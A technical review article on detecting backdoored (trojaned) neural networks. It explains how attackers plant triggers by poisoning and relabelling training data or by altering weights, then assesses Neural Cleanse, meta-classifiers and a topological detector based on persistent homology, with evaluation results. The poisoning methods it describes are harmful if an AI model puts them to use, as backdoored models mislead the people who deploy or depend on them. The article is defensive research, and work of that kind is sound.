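# Topological signatures of backdoored neural networks, and how well trojan detectors transfer to new architectures and attacks

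## Trojaned networks and the task of detecting them

A trojaned (or backdoored) neural network gives the output an attacker wants when its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. On other inputs it performs about as well as a clean model, which is a network without a deliberately planted backdoor. Most research on trojaned networks concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each label on a fixed list.

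NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes backdoors as poisoning attacks, which it defines as attacks on the training stage of a machine-learning system. Some poisoning attacks degrade a model on all inputs, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal them. A backdoor affects only inputs that carry the trigger, and whoever tests the model has no such inputs, so its measured accuracy looks normal.

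### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually trojan a network by tampering with its training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on a share of the training images, and changes those images' labels to the target. The network then trains on both clean and altered images. To do well on both, it has to learn the ordinary task and also a rule that the trigger overrides everything else in the image.

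Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, write a triggered input as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Here x is the original image, d is the pattern (the trigger's colours), and m is a mask with one value per pixel, multiplied pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the trigger's value where m is 1. For a white 4×4 square in the corner of a 28×28 image, m is 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 768. Values in between mix the two, so a mask of 0.1 everywhere blends the pattern faintly into the whole image. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used blended triggers of this sort that supplied 5% to 20% of each pixel's value.

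In the standard example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to find US road signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The trojaned network classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user who had no version without the trojan for comparison would hardly notice.

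The 90.3% figure is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. High rates are easy to reach. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data in four recognition tasks. The attack success rate exceeded 97% in every task, and the poisoning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 2.62 percentage points.

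Backdoors can also take other forms. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every label by one, so the network classifies a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. An attacker can also alter the weights, the numerical parameters normally set by training, without changing the training data. Other attacks poison images without changing their labels, or replace the visible patch with a slight warping of the image.

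### The detection task

Trojans are a risk both for people who hire an outside company to train a network and for those who download a trained network and adapt it. Adapting a trojaned network does not reliably remove the trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger. The trigger lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

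Neither group usually sees the original training data, so the evidence has to come from the model itself. The task is to decide whether a trained model is trojaned, given the model and at most a few clean inputs. A detector is any procedure that takes the whole model and returns a score for how likely it is to be trojaned. Xu and colleagues distinguish this model-level detection from dataset-level detection, which looks for poisoned examples in the training data, and from input-level detection, which screens each input while the model is in use. A practical advantage of model-level detection is that the user runs it once, before deployment.

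Clean and trojaned models are not always easy to tell apart, even in principle, because the definition depends on whether someone tampered with the model on purpose. Every classifier makes mistakes, and small patches optimised after training can make a clean one give the wrong answer. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describe false alarms from ordinary misclassification as a major issue throughout. They also report no sign so far of hidden triggers in real-world use. Detectors are therefore tested on models that researchers built, which reflect researchers' ideas of what an attacker would do.

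Trojan detectors differ in the access they need to a model. Those that examine its weights or the topology of its neuron activity need white-box access, which lets the defender read the weights and record internal activations, the values neurons take on a given input. Those that rely on the model's responses to test inputs need only black-box access, where the defender can only send inputs, called queries, and see the output probabilities. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ArcGen* that users of a cloud service have only black-box access.

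The main alternative to a learned detector is to search for the trigger directly, and the best-known method is Neural Cleanse. For each label t, it looks for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model classify clean images as t. It does this by minimising the classification error towards t plus a penalty λ·|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images are classified as t. Every label in a clean model should need a fairly large change, whereas the backdoor in a trojaned model lets a much smaller change produce the target label. An outlier test then measures how far each label's mask size lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and flags any label more than 2 units below it. The method requires no labelled collection of other models, but it needs correctly labelled clean images and,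 in its usual form, white-box access to compute gradients. It is also slow when there are many labels, taking 5.2 hours on a face-recognition model with 1,283 of them. It also assumes that most labels are not targets. When there are only two labels, the outlier test can never flag either one, because both lie equally far from the median and score about 0.67.

Neural Cleanse remains a common baseline. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) includes it among seven comparison methods on a benchmark of 14 network architectures. Reese and colleagues call trigger search in general "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

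### Learning from labelled models

A learned detector is trained on a collection of labelled networks. Each training example is an entire network f with a label b, which is 1 if the network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. A feature function F turns each network into a list of numbers, and a classifier g learns to predict b from that list. The score for a suspect network f is then g(F(f)). Such a detector is called a meta-classifier. The methods differ mainly in F, which may summarise the topology of neuron activity, record the network's outputs on chosen inputs, or extract features from the weights.

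The attraction is that nobody has to specify in advance what a backdoor looks like from the inside. The drawback is the price of the training set, since one example costs one full training run. Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, half of them clean and half trojaned. At about 12 seconds each, plus 125 seconds for the meta-classifier, this took roughly 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect model afterwards took under 3 milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On those figures the learned detector saves time only after about 860 suspect models, all of them for the same digit task. (A smaller collection lowers the threshold, and Xu and colleagues still got good results with 256 networks.)

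Digit classifiers take about as little compute to train as any neural network. The compute needed rises quickly with larger models and a wider range of model types. Yang and colleagues used 16,896 models to evaluate their detector. TrojAI produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, with weights that take up about 3.3 terabytes. Most research groups work with far fewer. Zheng and colleagues had 120 to 140 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, which is very few examples by machine learning standards.

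Besides taking computing time, training a meta-classifier requires the defender to guess at triggers and attack methods in order to make the trojaned examples. The meta-classifier learns to separate clean models from models trojaned according to those guesses.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half:

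AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½·P(s₁ = s₀)

where s₁ is the score of the trojaned model and s₀ that of the clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. It should not be confused with the attack success rate, which measures how well the backdoor works and has nothing to do with the detector. When Zheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their digit and object classifiers, its AUC lay between about 0.48 and 0.64, so on those models it did little better than a coin toss.

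TrojAI adopted AUC because it depends only on how a detector ranks models, not on whether its scores are sensible probabilities. The programme first used cross-entropy, which punishes confident errors severely, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities instead of telling the models apart. However, a high AUC does not supply a threshold for flagging a model as trojaned. Test collections are also usually half trojaned, which real repositories presumably are not. If one model in a hundred is trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, only about one in twelve of the models it flags is trojaned.

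### Four ways a suspect model can differ from the training models

Supervised learning works best when the test examples resemble the training examples. A defender cannot count on that, because the attacker chooses the backdoor and often the network too. The test examples can differ from the training examples in four important ways, singly or together.

- The trigger may have another shape, size, position or colour. A detector whose training models all had small square patches may have to judge a model that responds to a large watermark.
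- The attack type may be new. This covers how the attacker planted the backdoor (poisoned data or altered weights, for example) and what it does (one target label or all-to-all). It also covers triggers such as warping that do not fit the mask formula.
- The architecture may be one that the training collection did not include. The number of layers, their width and the way they connect all affect a network's weights, its activations and its typical outputs, with or without a backdoor.
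- The dataset or task may differ. Sometimes the detector then cannot run at all. If it reads the answers to ten queries from ten-label models, it expects 100 numbers, and a traffic-sign model with 43 labels returns 430.

Good performance under one of these changes is little evidence of good performance under the others. This is true even of Neural Cleanse, which has no training set but is limited in much the same way by its assumptions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it reached an AUC of 0.92 on digit classifiers with patch triggers and a single target label, but only 0.51 on all-to-all backdoors. An all-to-all trigger sends different inputs to different labels, so no single label has the shortcut from all the others that Neural Cleanse searches for.

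The meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues has a different weakness. It worked well on new kinds of triggers but failed on a new architecture. Its training triggers were either patches of at most 5×5 pixels or faint overlays, yet its AUC stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 on digit classifiers with much larger triggers, such as hearts and diagonal stripes. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to traffic-sign classifiers, they measured an AUC of 0.98 on a simple network of a design present in training, but 0.47 on MobileNetV2, which was absent from training.

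Xu and colleagues had also tested their detector on unseen architectures, using networks that tell dogs from cats, and reported AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90. They had trained the detector on models with five other architectures. Each AUC is based on only 16 trojaned and 16 clean models, so a few unusual models could change it noticeably. The two sets of experiments also differ in data and task, so the gap between their results has more than one possible cause.

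Published evaluations seldom vary all four conditions. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, another collection of small images, and that most used simple visible patches. Only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K, a larger and harder collection of photographs. When the reviewers reran 16 of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments, effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Their sample includes methods that clean training data or repair models, so it is better evidence about how the field tests defences than about any particular detector.

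## Turning neuron activity into topological features

A trigger has to override the rest of the image, so the neurons that determine a trojaned network's output should depend closely on neurons that respond to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues look for signs of this dependence in the correlations between neurons' activations, which they summarize in 12 numbers. These numbers are the network's features F(f), and a small neural network, the classifier g, turns them into a score.

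The detector computes the features in five steps:

1. Feed n images to the network and record the activation of each neuron on each image.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons.
3. Give every pair the weight 1 − ρ, so that strongly correlated neurons count as close together.
4. Link the neurons in order of weight, closest pairs first, and record when groups of neurons merge and when loops appear and fill in.
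5. Summarise that record in 12 numbers.

### The correlation graph

Suppose the network has m neurons and receives n inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The activation vector vᵢ lists neuron i's activations on those inputs. The correlation between two neurons is close to 1 if their activations rise and fall together across inputs, 0 if their activations have no linear relation, and close to −1 if one rises whenever the other falls.

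Zheng and colleagues define the correlation in a general form:

ρᵢⱼ = Ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ) / √(Ψ(vᵢ, vᵢ) · Ψ(vⱼ, vⱼ))

Here Ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ) is the average, over the n inputs, of a function ψ that compares the two neurons' activations on the same input. If ψ subtracts each neuron's mean from its activation and multiplies the results, the formula gives the Pearson correlation. A neuron with the same activation on every input makes the denominator zero, so its Pearson correlation is undefined, and the defender has to leave the neuron out or assign the correlation a value by convention.

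The correlation graph has one point per neuron and an edge between every pair, which makes m(m − 1)/2 edges. The weight of an edge is wᵢⱼ = 1 − ρᵢⱼ. It is 0 for perfectly correlated neurons, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. (Strictly speaking this is not a distance, since the route through a third neuron can be shorter than the direct one, but the method only needs a number for each pair.)

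Edges in this graph can join neurons that are not physically connected in the network. The edge between two neurons ten layers apart can have a small weight if they respond to the same inputs. Some earlier topological methods used the network's own wiring as the graph, and Zheng and colleagues object that such methods cannot capture interactions between distant layers. Corneanu and colleagues had already used a correlation graph to estimate a network's test error without a test set, and the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes the trojan detector's approach as very similar to work of that kind.

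### Components, loops and their lifetimes

The neurons start as separate points, and a threshold t rises from 0. At each value of t, an edge joins every pair of neurons whose weight is at most t, so strongly correlated pairs are joined before weakly correlated ones.

A connected component, or feature of dimension 0, is a group of neurons in which a path of edges links every pair. At t = 0, each neuron is normally its own component. As the threshold rises, new edges merge components.

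A loop, or feature of dimension 1, is a closed path of edges around a gap. *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, 2021) describes a loop of neurons as having high correlation along the path and low correlation across the gap. When the threshold is high enough, edges cross the gap too. The method fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its edges are present, and the loop ends when triangles cover the gap.

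The birth of a component or loop is the threshold at which it appears. Its death is the threshold at which the component merges with another or the loop fills in, and its persistence is death minus birth. A loop has high persistence when the correlations along it differ greatly from those across it. Loops with very low persistence may just be noise in the correlation estimates.

Formally, the method assigns each point, edge and triangle the threshold at which it enters:

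- φ(i) = 0 for a neuron
- φ(i, j) = 1 − ρᵢⱼ for an edge
- φ(i, j, k) = the largest of φ(i, j), φ(i, k) and φ(j, k) for a triangle

The structure at threshold t contains everything with φ ≤ t. As t rises, these structures form a nested sequence called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. A persistence diagram plots each component or loop as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Points far above the diagonal represent long-lived features.

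All components are born at 0, so only their death times vary. A network with m neurons has m − 1 deaths, because the last component has nothing left to merge with. These deaths occur at the same thresholds at which single-linkage clustering, a standard way of grouping data, merges clusters. A low average death time therefore means that most neurons are strongly correlated with at least one other neuron or group of neurons.

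### An example with four neurons

For example, four neurons A, B, C and D could form a ring. Neighbours (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) have correlation 0.6 and edge weight 0.4, while diagonal pairs (A and C, B and D) have correlation 0.3 and edge weight 0.7.

No edges enter until the threshold reaches 0.4, when all four neighbour edges enter at once. Three of them join the four neurons into one component, which gives three component deaths at 0.4, and the fourth closes the ring. No triangle is present yet, because any three of the neurons include a diagonal pair, so a loop is born at 0.4. At 0.7 the diagonals enter, the triangles fill in, and the loop dies with a persistence of 0.3.

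If all six correlations are 0.3 instead, every edge and triangle enters at 0.7, so the components merge there and no loop lasts for any interval.

A third case shows how loops capture structure that components miss. If only the correlation between D and A in the earlier ring drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the remaining strong edges form a chain from A to D. The components still merge at 0.4, but the loop is gone.

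| | Ring | Chain | All correlations 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of components | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Average death time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Loop (birth, death) | (0.4, 0.7) | none | none |
| Maximum persistence of loops | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If A is in an early layer and D in a late one, the edge between them is a small version of the shortcut that Zheng and colleagues report in trojaned models. Maximum persistence, unlike average death time, can distinguish the ring from the chain.

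### The 12 features

A real network's diagrams contain hundreds or thousands of points, and the number varies with the network. A classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, so the detector computes summary statistics. Zheng and colleagues mention more elaborate ways of learning from persistence diagrams but preferred simple statistics that are easier to interpret.

Zheng and colleagues name three kinds of statistic: maximum persistence, average death time and average mid-life, where the mid-life of a point is (birth + death)/2. The loop in the ring has a mid-life of 0.55. The paper refers to its supplement for the complete list of 12 features, but the supplement does not contain one, so anyone who wants to reproduce the detector exactly has to consult their released code. Their statistical tests rely mainly on two features, the average death time of components and the maximum persistence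 of loops.

### Perturbed images in place of triggered ones

Correlations between neurons depend on the inputs. If a backdoor makes certain neurons respond together, the effect should be clearest on images that carry the trigger. Zheng and colleagues used triggered images when they first compared clean and trojaned models, but the practical detector has only a few clean images, too few to estimate correlations reliably.

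The detector therefore makes its own inputs by pixel-wise perturbation. For each clean image, the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues repeats the following a set number of times:

1. Copy the image.
2. Choose one of its d pixel values at random.
3. Replace that value with a random one from the allowed range.
4. Add the altered copy to the collection.

The paper's main text describes a slightly different procedure, which changes every pixel or small patch in turn. Changing each pixel of a 28×28 digit image once gives 784 inputs, so ten clean images would give 7,840.

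The defender does not have to guess the trigger's shape, colour or position, which is an advantage over methods that search for the trigger. However, changing one pixel will rarely activate a backdoor that responds to a whole patch, so the method relies on the backdoor affecting how neurons respond together even when it is inactive. Zheng and colleagues checked this by repeating their comparison on digit classifiers with perturbed images, and the topological difference remained. That result covers only one kind of model and trigger. The method does not guarantee that a backdoor with a very different trigger, such as a slight warping of the whole image, would produce a detectable difference on these inputs.

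### Tracing a loop back to neurons

A point in the loop diagram gives only two thresholds. Identifying the neurons involved requires recovering the loop itself, which the standard algorithm for persistent homology does as a by-product.

The algorithm gives every triangle a column that marks its three edges. It sorts the edges and triangles by the threshold at which they enter, then works through the columns from left to right. The last marked edge in a column is its pivot. If an earlier column has the same pivot, the algorithm adds that column to the current one, and any edge marked in both cancels out. It repeats this until no earlier column has the same pivot or the current column is empty. Each remaining pivot is the edge that closed a loop, and the column's triangle is the one that filled it.

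For the ring of four neurons, the sorted edges are AB, BC, CD, DA, AC and BD. The column for triangle ABC has marks at AB, BC and AC, so its pivot is AC. Edge AC and triangle ABC both enter at 0.7, so this loop has zero persistence and can be ignored. The column for triangle ACD has marks at CD, DA and AC. Its pivot is also AC, so the algorithm adds the column for ABC. The two marks at AC cancel, leaving AB, BC, CD and DA, with DA as the new pivot. These four edges form the ring. Edge DA enters at 0.4 and triangle ACD at 0.7, so the ring appears in the diagram as the point (0.4, 0.7).

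In a real network, each edge connects two neurons in known layers, so an analyst can see whether a persistent loop links early layers to late ones. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, several loops can run around the same gap through different neurons, and the algorithm returns only one of them. A recovered loop is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a backdoor, but it does not prove that its neurons carry one. The detector uses only the statistics, not the recovered loops.

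### How many inputs are enough

The detector estimates correlations from a finite number of inputs, so the resulting diagram is also an estimate. The true diagram is the one that exact correlations over the whole distribution of inputs would give. Zheng and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true diagram as the number of inputs grows (Theorem 2 in their preprint, Theorem 1 in the published version).

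The theorem measures the difference between two diagrams by the bottleneck distance. A matching pairs every point in either diagram with a point in the other or with the nearest point on the diagonal. Each matching has a largest change in birth or death between paired points, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest such value over all matchings. The ring's loop diagram has one point at (0.4, 0.7), and the diagram for uniform correlations has none. The ring's point therefore pairs with the diagonal point (0.55, 0.55), which changes its birth and death by 0.15 each, so the distance is 0.15.

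Suppose there are N models with at most m* neurons each, and that each model's inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that |ψ| never exceeds R and that the expected value of ψ(vᵢ, vᵢ) is at least r > 0 for every neuron, which rules out neurons that never respond. If the number of inputs for each model is at least

16·R⁶·(ln N + 2 ln m* + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴·ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N estimated diagrams lies within bottleneck distance ε of its true diagram.

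The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, to show that each estimated correlation is probably accurate. It then adds up the chances of failure over all pairs of neurons and all models to show that all the estimates are probably accurate at once. Finally, it applies a known stability theorem, which says that no diagram moves by more than ε if no edge weight changes by more than ε.

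If R and r are both 1, the formula requires about 36,000 inputs per model for 140 models with 1,496 neurons each, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Halving the error quadruples that number, while a hundred times as many neurons raises it by only about 41%. These growth rates are more informative than the exact figure, because rescaling all the activations changes R⁶/r⁴ without changing any correlation.

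The theorem supports the conclusion that two models' true diagrams differ if their estimated diagrams differ by more than 2ε and each estimate is within ε of the truth. It does not show that trojaned and clean models have different diagrams. It also applies less well to the practical detector than to the experiments with full training data, because the detector uses perturbed copies of a few images, which are not independent draws from the distribution of natural images. Adding more copies makes the estimate more precise for those images, but other images might still give a different diagram.

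### Computing cost and the choice of neurons

Triangles account for nearly all of the computation. The preprint by Zheng and colleagues reports timings for correlation matrices of 1,496 neurons. The complete structure on that many neurons has about 1.1 million edges and 557 million triangles, and doubling the number of neurons would multiply the triangles by eight. In the worst case, the standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of edges and triangles, but modern implementations come closer to linear growth on practical inputs.

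The reduction took 28 seconds per model on average, or a little over an hour for 140 models, on a single processor core of a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds. Models that needed the complete structure took two to two and a half minutes, and some others took less than a second. The difference comes from a preliminary step that finds the largest death time and discards all edges above it. In one model this left 664,494 elements out of 558 million, but in another it left 507 million. The timings include recovering loops, which the detector can skip, but exclude running the network and computing the correlations.

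Most networks have far more than 1,496 neurons. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a separate activation at each position in the image, so 64 filters on a 32×32 grid give 65,536 activations and about 2.1 billion pairs. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* reports that in closely related work, it was infeasible to compute diagrams from all neurons and all training examples. Some selection is therefore necessary, but neither the paper by Zheng and colleagues nor its supplement gives a rule for choosing the neurons.

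The choice could affect what the detector finds. If a backdoor involved only 20 of those 65,536 activations, a uniform random sample of 1,496 would include fewer than one of them on average. A backdoor that raised correlations throughout the network would be much more likely to show up in the sample. Average death time is therefore probably more robust than the persistence of a single loop, though that also depends on how evenly the sample covers the layers.

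### The same 12 numbers for every architecture

The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but its weight matrices change. A detector that reads the weights has to account for this. The swap only reorders the rows and columns of the correlation matrix. Every pair of neurons keeps its correlation, so the same edges enter at the same thresholds and the persistence diagram does not change, which makes the topological features permutation-invariant.

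The feature vector also has a fixed length, because the maximum or average of any number of points is a single number. LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network from the 1990s, and DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, both yield 12 features, so the same classifier can accept either set. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024), a thesis on the topology of networks' internal representations, describes difficulty transferring between architectures as the main drawback of weight-based methods.

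As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues also computed eight features directly from the correlation matrix, without using topology. These are the matrix's five largest singular values, which measure its strongest patterns, and its overall size at each of three levels of thresholding. Like the topological features, they form a list of fixed length that does not depend on how the neurons are numbered.

But a feature that exists for every architecture may have a different typical value in each. If we add an exact copy of each neuron to the ring of four, each copy has correlation 1 with its original. Four additional components therefore die at 0, and the average death time falls from 0.4 to (3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0)/7, or about 0.17, although the network has gained no new behaviour and no backdoor. The maximum persistence stays at 0.3, so one feature changes while the other does not. Real layers seldom contain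 exact copies, but a wide layer probably contains more near-copies than a narrow one.

The way layers connect also affects the features. Each block of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, adds its input to its output, and DenseNet passes the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones. Both designs can produce strong correlations between distant layers in a clean model, a pattern the detector uses as a sign of a trojan. Depth, the choice of neurons and the input images can also shift the features.

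A classifier trained on one architecture learns which values are unusual for that architecture, so its decision boundary may be wrong for another. In later experiments, detector scores did shift between architectures. In 2021 Chen, a co-author of the method, listed generalisation across architectures among the challenges of trojan detection. The published experiments with the topological detector avoid the problem by reporting results for each architecture separately.

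## Evidence that trojaned networks have a distinct topology

The main evidence comes from networks that classify handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet18 networks on clean MNIST images and another 70 on MNIST with triggered images mixed in. The two groups performed about equally well on clean test images. The persistence diagrams for all 140 networks were computed from their activations on a mixture of clean and triggered images, so the diagrams did not differ merely because only one group was shown triggers at this stage.

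Components died earlier on average in the trojaned networks, which means that their neurons tended to be more strongly correlated. The longest-lived loop also persisted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level in a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within each group. The suggested reason is that a trojaned network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, so more neurons are active and become correlated through the neurons between them.

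A feature's average can differ significantly between trojaned and clean networks even when the feature is a poor detector. With 70 networks in each group and roughly bell-shaped distributions, a feature can pass a t-test at the 1% level with an AUC of only about 0.62. The detector's results, given below, better show how much the two groups overlap.

### The shortcut hypothesis

To find what produced the long-lived loops, Zheng and colleagues traced them back to neurons. In trojaned networks, the most persistent loop often contained an edge between an early layer and a late one, which clean networks rarely had. Zheng and colleagues call these edges shortcuts and compare them to a reflex arc, the nerve pathway that produces a reflex without input from the brain.

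Their explanation is that the trigger is usually a small local pattern, which neurons in early layers can recognise. The activations of some neurons near the output should then rise and fall with those of the early neurons.

The supplement to the paper tests this idea on all 140 networks, using only triggered images as inputs. It defines an edge's length as the number of layers between its two neurons. The edges that merge components were longer on average in trojaned networks (p < 0.001). For the 500 most persistent loops in each network, the supplement averages the length of each loop's longest edge. This average was also higher in trojaned networks, but the p-value was 0.017, which with this many networks corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.6.

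Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had clearly long shortcuts in their most persistent loops. Zheng and colleagues leave open why these networks differ from the rest. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the backdoor also works in the other 60 or so. It may be that correlation rises in trojaned networks generally, but a visible link between distant layers appears only in some of them.

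The hypothesis would also be weaker if the neurons at the ends of a shortcut didn't carry the backdoor. If they do, disabling them should sharply lower the attack success rate but leave most of the clean accuracy intact. The paper reports no such experiment. Another useful control would be a network trained on images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that it learns from the same pattern without acquiring a backdoor. If its topology matched that of the trojaned networks, the altered images would be a more likely cause than the backdoor.

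### A theorem about two small networks

Zheng and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can change a network's topology (Theorem 1 in their preprint). The proof uses four clusters of artificial data at the corners of a square. The original data occupy the two bottom clusters, and the correct label depends only on whether a point is on the left or right. A trigger moves a point straight up to the top cluster on the same side. This move doesn't change the label a clean network assigns, but it reverses the label a trojaned network assigns.

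Both networks have two hidden layers with four neurons each, and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. The theorem states that there is a clean network with error at most η on the original data and a trojaned network with error at most η on the trojaned data, and that their loop diagrams are at least 0.9 apart in bottleneck distance. The clusters are far enough apart to make these error rates possible.

The proof constructs the two networks explicitly. Every hidden neuron in the clean network responds either to "left" or to "right", so any two neurons are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated. All edges therefore enter at 0 or 2, and no loop persists over any interval.

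The trojaned network has to combine both directions. Its first layer has one neuron each for left, right, top and bottom, and its second layer has one neuron for each corner. When the four clusters are equally common, the correlations work out as follows:

- A corner neuron and either of its two sides (top left and left, for example) have correlation 1/√3, or about 0.58, so their edge enters at 0.42. There are eight such edges, and they form a ring through all eight neurons.
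- A horizontal and a vertical side neuron have correlation 0, so their edge enters at 1. These edges cut off the ring's corners but leave its centre open.
- Two corner neurons have correlation −1/3, so their edge enters at 1.33. Triangles then cover the ring and the loop dies.

The loop therefore has a persistence of about 0.91, which is where the theorem's 0.9 comes from. But under the paper's definition of bottleneck distance, an unmatched loop contributes only half its persistence, so the correct distance is about 0.46. The diagrams still differ, but by about half as much as the theorem states.

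The theorem covers only one pair of networks, built by hand for one distribution, and training might produce others. It therefore doesn't show that trojaned networks in general have a distinct topology. A clean network can even have exactly the same diagram as the trojaned one. If the output adds the two left-hand corner neurons, a network with the trojaned network's hidden layers classifies every point correctly as left or right, with or without the trigger. The hidden activations are unchanged, so the loop remains. Whether a backdoor shows up in the topology thus depends on how a network solves its task, and only experiments on trained networks can settle that.

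### How well the detector worked

Zheng and colleagues tested the complete detector, with its 12 features and perturbed clean images, on four combinations of dataset and architecture. Every attack placed a trigger shaped like a reversed λ in a random corner of images from one class and relabeled those images as one other class. They also tested the detector on two groups of models from Round 1 of TrojAI. Those models classify artificial traffic signs into five classes, and their triggers are random polygons that cause images from every class to be classified as one target class.

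The detector was compared with Neural Cleanse, with litmus patterns (test images optimised so that clean and trojaned models give different outputs) and with DFTND, which compares a network's internal responses to clean and adversarially altered images. On the four synthetic sets, it was also compared with the eight features computed directly from the correlation matrix. The figures below are average AUCs over five repetitions.

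| Models | Topological features | Raw correlations | Best of the other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet50 | 0.87 | not tested | 0.62 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet-121 | 0.69 | not tested | 0.63 |

The large lead over raw correlations suggests that the topological features capture information that simple summaries of the same matrix miss. It does not show that shortcuts are responsible, because the published results combine all 12 features. Components merging early, which requires no loops, may account for much of the lead.

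The comparisons with the other methods need some caution. Neural Cleanse assumes a trigger that works on every class, but the backdoors in the synthetic sets affected only one. On the TrojAI models, the litmus patterns were trained on a random batch of 500 models in each pass instead of the full set, and DFTND's threshold was set using 200 models. These shortcuts kept the running time reasonable but may have made both methods less accurate.

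The test sets were also small. Each repetition trained the detector on 80% of the models and tested it on the other 20%, which was 24 to 28 models in the synthetic sets. The lower results on TrojAI are probably closer to what a defender could expect, because the triggers varied in shape and the share of poisoned images ranged from 5% to 50%. On the DenseNet models, the detector's accuracy was 62%, about the same as that of litmus patterns (63%).

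None of these figures measures transfer to a new architecture, since each detector was evidently trained and tested on the same one. Round 1 also included InceptionV3, but the published table covers only ResNet and DenseNet, without explanation. Training a detector on those two and testing it on InceptionV3 would have measured transfer directly.

### Other attacks, and similar signs without a trojan

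*Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) is the closest thing to an independent replication, and it covers a much wider range of attacks. Dolatabadi et al. trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor attacks, and 70 on clean data. They built the correlation graph in the same way and recorded the average persistence of each network's five most persistent loops.

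The last column of the table is an estimate of how well this single number would separate each group from the clean networks. It is based on the published averages and standard deviations and assumes the values are roughly normally distributed. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not train a detector.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Persistence of top five loops | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
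| None (clean) | – | – | 0.099 | – |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 98.6% | 0.108 | 0.58 |
| Blended | faint overlay | 83.8% | 0.119 | 0.70 |
| PhysicalBA | patch for use on real objects | 96.6% | 0.127 | 0.77 |
| Refool | reflection | 96.7% | 0.138 | 0.80 |
| ISSBA | invisible, different for each image | 99.9% | 0.155 | 0.94 |
| IAD | different for each image | 96.6% | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| BadNets | fixed patch | 97.3% | 0.176 | 0.97 |
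| Label-consistent | patch, with labels left correct | 99.8% | 0.195 | 0.99 |

All eight averages are higher than the clean average, which supports the original finding on a second dataset. The estimate for BadNets matches the full detector's AUC of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 ResNets with a patch trigger.

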